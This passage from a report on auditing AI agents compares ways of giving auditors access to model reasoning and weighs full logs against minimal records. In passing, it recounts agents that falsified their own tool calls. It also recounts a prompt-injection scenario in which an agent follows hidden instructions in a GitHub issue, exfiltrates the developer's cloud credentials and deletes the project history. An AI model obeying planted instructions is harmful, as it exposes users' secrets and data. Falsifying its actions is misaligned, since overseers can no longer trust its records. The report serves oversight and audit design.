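Supervised reading exposes the text least, but auditors may be unable to check details after they leave, as METR's and Redwood's investigators found at OpenAI. It also requires the provider's continued cooperation, so it is poorly suited to disputes with the provider.

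Accreditation would let auditors work for longer and with better tools, if the terms protected their independence. OpenAI temporarily required AISI to process reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which shows how a provider can grant access and still limit what an auditor can find out. An accreditation scheme could guarantee that auditors choose which model they use to review the reasoning and keep their access until they finish the report. In return, auditors could accept penalties for leaks and a log of every passage they open. However, admitting more auditors would make a leak more likely.

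With a third-party key, the provider encrypts each response's reasoning so that an independent organisation can unlock it, and the customer stores the encrypted copy. If a court or an agreed procedure allows it, the organisation unlocks the disputed run. This is the only one of the three methods that still works after the provider deletes its copy or stops cooperating. The main danger is that someone who steals the key could read every stored run they obtain. Splitting the key between two organisations, so that neither can read anything alone, would reduce this risk. The provider could still encrypt something other than the real reasoning, and nobody else would know until an auditor opened it.

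Nobody has tested these arrangements against each other. The evidence for the first two comes from a few cases, and the argument for the third is based on how encryption works.

### Full logs or only the checked facts

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a scenario that shows why an auditor might want to see everything. A developer asks an agent to summarise the issues reported on GitHub. One issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, sending the developer's cloud credentials to an outsider and deleting the project's history. The log contains only tool calls that look legitimate, so the auditor needs the text of that issue to find the cause.

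Full logs also help answer questions nobody thought of in advance. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' raw reasoning showed that some had falsified their own tool calls. The designers of a minimal log would probably not have included a field for this.

Zhu and Wang argue that a complete transcript is "neither necessary nor always safe". It can contain private data, confidential prompts, instructions planted by an attacker and a lot of irrelevant deliberation. An auditor needs three numbers to check whether an agent exported more records than the user allowed, and reading the agent's reasoning would only expose more private data.

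This is convincing when the auditor knows the question beforehand. In the GitHub scenario, Zhu and Wang's record would show that untrusted text was involved and contain its hash, but not the instructions themselves. They accept that a later investigation would depend on someone having kept the original under separate access. Their approach therefore reduces how many people see the full text, but doesn't remove the need to keep it for cases the checks didn't anticipate.

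A company could therefore record the checked facts in its everyday log and seal the full text, opening it only when a run is disputed. It would still have to decide how long to keep the sealed text. Keeping it longer helps auditors investigate incidents discovered late, but it also means a breach could expose more private data.
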